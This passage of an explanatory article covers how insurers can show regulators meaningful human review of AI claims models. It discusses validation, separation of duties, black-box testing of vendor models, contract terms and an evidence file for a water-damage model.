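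The working group also narrowed the questions about models. Regulators may now exclude generalized linear models and other fixed, transparent models from the Supplement, on the grounds that they already see these models in rate filings, the documents that insurers submit to justify their prices. This is a good reason to exclude a pricing model, but not a model that sorts claims, which a rate filing normally wouldn't include. The working group kept the exclusion optional despite requests to make it automatic. In version 5.0, it had warned that these models can also cause unfair discrimination.

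| Topic | Version 7.0 | Why it matters for expert review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proxies, such as a postcode that stands in for race | Drops the question on testing for them | A reviewer who sees one file at a time is unlikely to notice a proxy |
| Agentic AI | Drops the separate question in Exhibit C | The three tests still apply |
| Data | Limits Exhibit D to high-risk models | Insurers must be able to justify a low risk rating |
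| Prior authorization | Names it as an example of direct consumer impact | Health insurers can't treat it as back-office work |
| AI that staff use without permission | Keeps the question | An adjuster may paste a claim into a public chatbot |

The dispute over how to define an adverse impact on consumers was harder to settle. Insurers wanted the definition to cover only decisions that break regulatory standards, because otherwise a lawful premium increase or refusal to renew a policy could count. The working group refused. Insurers are right that the broader definition will include many proper decisions. But the narrower one would let an insurer decide for itself which denials were lawful and leave them out of its answer, so an examiner couldn't check whether they were.

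An insurer may also worry that records of its reviewers' mistakes will be used in a lawsuit. The Supplement provides for confidentiality only as far as each state's law allows, and the court in the UnitedHealth case ordered the company to produce records on its staff's performance and discipline. Lawyers should advise on how to organise these records before the insurer creates them. But an insurer that avoids looking for errors will go on denying valid claims, and the customers could still sue.

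### Who checks what

The department that runs a claims model should not also decide whether it works. Suppose a home insurer uses a model that reads water damage claims and recommends payment or denial, and an adjuster decides every claim the model recommends denying.

The business owner, probably the head of property claims, decides what the model may be used for. She keeps the model's inventory entry up to date, provides enough adjusters and acts on bad results. She is also responsible for the backlog and the claims budget, so someone else should judge whether the review is good enough.

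Independent validators test the model before the insurer uses it and again after important changes. They check the data, try the model on recent claims that its developers haven't seen, and look for types of claim where it fails. They need the power to refuse approval and shouldn't report to the people who built the model. Version 7.0 includes questions on whether validation is independent and which changes trigger new approval or testing.

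Validators often test only the software. A validation report might show that the model is 94% accurate but not whether adjusters notice its errors in the other 6% of cases. The insurer should ask the validators to test the model and the adjusters together, using seeded errors and blind re-review.

Compliance staff check that the process follows the law in each state. For water damage claims, they confirm that adjusters meet the deadlines and that denial letters cite the right policy wording. They should also look for complaints about denials that the model recommended.

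Internal auditors test whether everyone else did what they said they did. An auditor might pick 40 denials and check whether the adjuster made each decision before the denial letter went out, or check that the model version in the validation report is the one now in use. Auditors shouldn't design controls that they will later audit. The EIOPA Opinion divides responsibilities similarly.

US actuaries must also follow Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 56, on modeling, which requires them to consider whether a model suits its intended purpose and to take reasonable steps to reduce the risk of relying on it. If someone else built the model, the actuary must try to gain a basic understanding of it and disclose the reliance. Standard No. 23, on data quality, generally requires the actuary to review whether data are reasonable and consistent, but not to conduct a full audit. These standards apply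 to the actuary's own work, so an actuary is not automatically responsible for a model that recommends denials.

The actuary still needs to know about the claims model, because it may change the pattern of payments. Suppose the insurer used to pay 40% of the cost of a month's water damage claims within 30 days, and the model raises this to 60%. If the claims will eventually cost $10 million, the insurer will have paid $6 million after 30 days. An actuary who applied the old pattern would estimate the total at 6 / 0.4 = $15 million and set aside $5 million too much. The insurer's financial auditor will want to see that the actuary knew about the change.

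A small insurer without five separate teams can hire an outside validator or have someone from another department re-review claims, but no one should check their own work.

### When the insurer can't see inside the model

Many insurers buy models whose workings the vendor keeps secret, yet regulators hold the insurer responsible for the results. Under version 7.0, an examiner may ask how the insurer gets enough evidence to monitor a vendor's model and how it finds out about important changes or incidents.

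An insurer can learn a lot by testing the model from the outside. It could keep 300 closed claims on which experts have agreed the right answers, and run them through the model every month and after each update. If an update gives new wrong answers on 1% of such claims, the chance that at least one appears in the test is:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

Because language models can be inconsistent, the insurer should run the test several times before an update to see how much variation is normal. The vendor shouldn't see the test claims, because it could train the model on them.

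The insurer can also test the model by changing one fact in a claim at a time. For example, it could submit two versions of a claim, one with a leak hidden inside a wall and the other with water running visibly down the kitchen cupboards for weeks. If the policy covers only hidden leaks and the model recommends denial both times, the model is missing the exception for hidden leaks. This test shows adjusters where to be careful, although it doesn't reveal how the model works.

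Some evidence has to come from the vendor. Imsirovic told regulators that testing rights and notice of important updates can be much harder to obtain than controls within the insurer's own power. Before signing a contract, the insurer should ask for:

- advance notice of changes, with a version number for every output
- access to logs, and permission to show them to regulators
- the right to test the model and publish nothing about it without needing the vendor's approval for each test
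- the ability to return to an earlier version
- the vendor's help in moving to another system if the contract ends

Vendors often offer a security audit report instead. It may show that a vendor protects customers' data, but it usually doesn't cover whether the model assesses water damage correctly. A vendor's own accuracy figure is more relevant, but the insurer needs to know which claims it was measured on and who decided the right answers.

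A large insurer can often negotiate these terms, but a small one may have to accept the vendor's standard contract. If the vendor won't give notice of changes, the insurer can test more often and limit the model to tasks where an adjuster can easily check the result. If the insurer can neither test the model nor stop it, it shouldn't use the model to recommend denials.

Regulators may eventually know more about a vendor's model than any of its customers do. As Imsirovic pointed out, many insurers may depend on the same provider, but each sees only its own results. If examiners find the same unusual denials at several insurers, they can look for a common cause. An insurer should therefore ask its vendor whether other customers have reported problems.

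### An evidence file for one claims model

Suppose the water damage model comes from a vendor and recommended 900 denials last quarter. Adjusters overrode 72, and later re-review confirmed that 54 of these overrides were right. Experts checked 150 of the 828 upheld denials in a blind re-review and found six wrong, or 4%, with a 95% interval of about 1.8% to 8.5%. The insurer therefore estimates that adjusters caught about 62% of the model's wrong denials, though the true figure could plausibly be between 44% and 78%.

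The file should begin with a one-page description of the model, its version and what it is allowed to do. The insurer can then list each claim it makes about human review, the evidence for that claim and the follow-up question it expects from the regulator or auditor.

| What the insurer claims | Evidence | What a sceptical examiner would ask next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An adjuster decides every denial before the letter goes out | Log of all 900 recommendations, with the times of each decision and letter | Can any other system issue a denial or change a signed decision? |
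| Adjusters are free to disagree | System permissions, pay rules and the 72 overrides | May I interview three adjusters without their managers? |
| Adjusters are qualified | Licences where the state requires them, training records and results on test claims | Who reviewed claims while the senior adjuster was on leave? |
| Adjusters read the file | Records of the pages they opened, and their written reasons | Why do 30 denials have the same sentence? |
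| Review catches errors | The re-review results, and 13 of 20 seeded errors caught | Who chose the sample, and did you pay the six customers whose denials were wrong? |
| Independent staff validated the model | Signed report with the model's version number | Is that version still in use, and what have the validators ever refused to approve? |
| The insurer knows when the vendor changes the model | Contract, update notices and monthly test results | Has a test ever found a change that the vendor didn't report? |
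| Bad results lead to action | An alert, the manager's decision and the claims the insurer reopened | Show me an alert after which you did nothing. |

The insurer should include answers to the follow-up questions in the file where it can, even if the answers are embarrassing. In this example, the adjusters missed seven of the 20 seeded errors. The insurer could explain that five of the seven involved leaks inside walls, that it now sends those claims to a specialist adjuster, and that it will test the change in March. An examiner is more likely to trust the other results if the insurer volunteers this one.

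In market conduct examinations, regulators have traditionally used a 7% error rate as the benchmark for claims files. The insurer's estimate of 4% is below that, but the upper end of its interval isn't, and an examiner may define an error differently. The insurer should report the interval, state how it defines an error, and enlarge the sample.

Before a real examination, the insurer can have an internal auditor conduct a practice one. She should pick claims from the payment and complaints systems, because the model's log would not show a claim that had bypassed it. For each claim, she tries to reconstruct the decision from the file alone. For a denied claim for a leak inside a wall, for example, she needs the photographs and policy as they stood on the day of the decision, the model's version and recommendation, the pages the adjuster opened, and the adjuster's reasons.

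If the adjuster has to explain the decision from memory, the record is incomplete. The insurer should add a dated note that says what is missing, fix the log for future claims, and have another adjuster decide the claim again. It shouldn't write reasons months later and file them as if they were part of the original decision.
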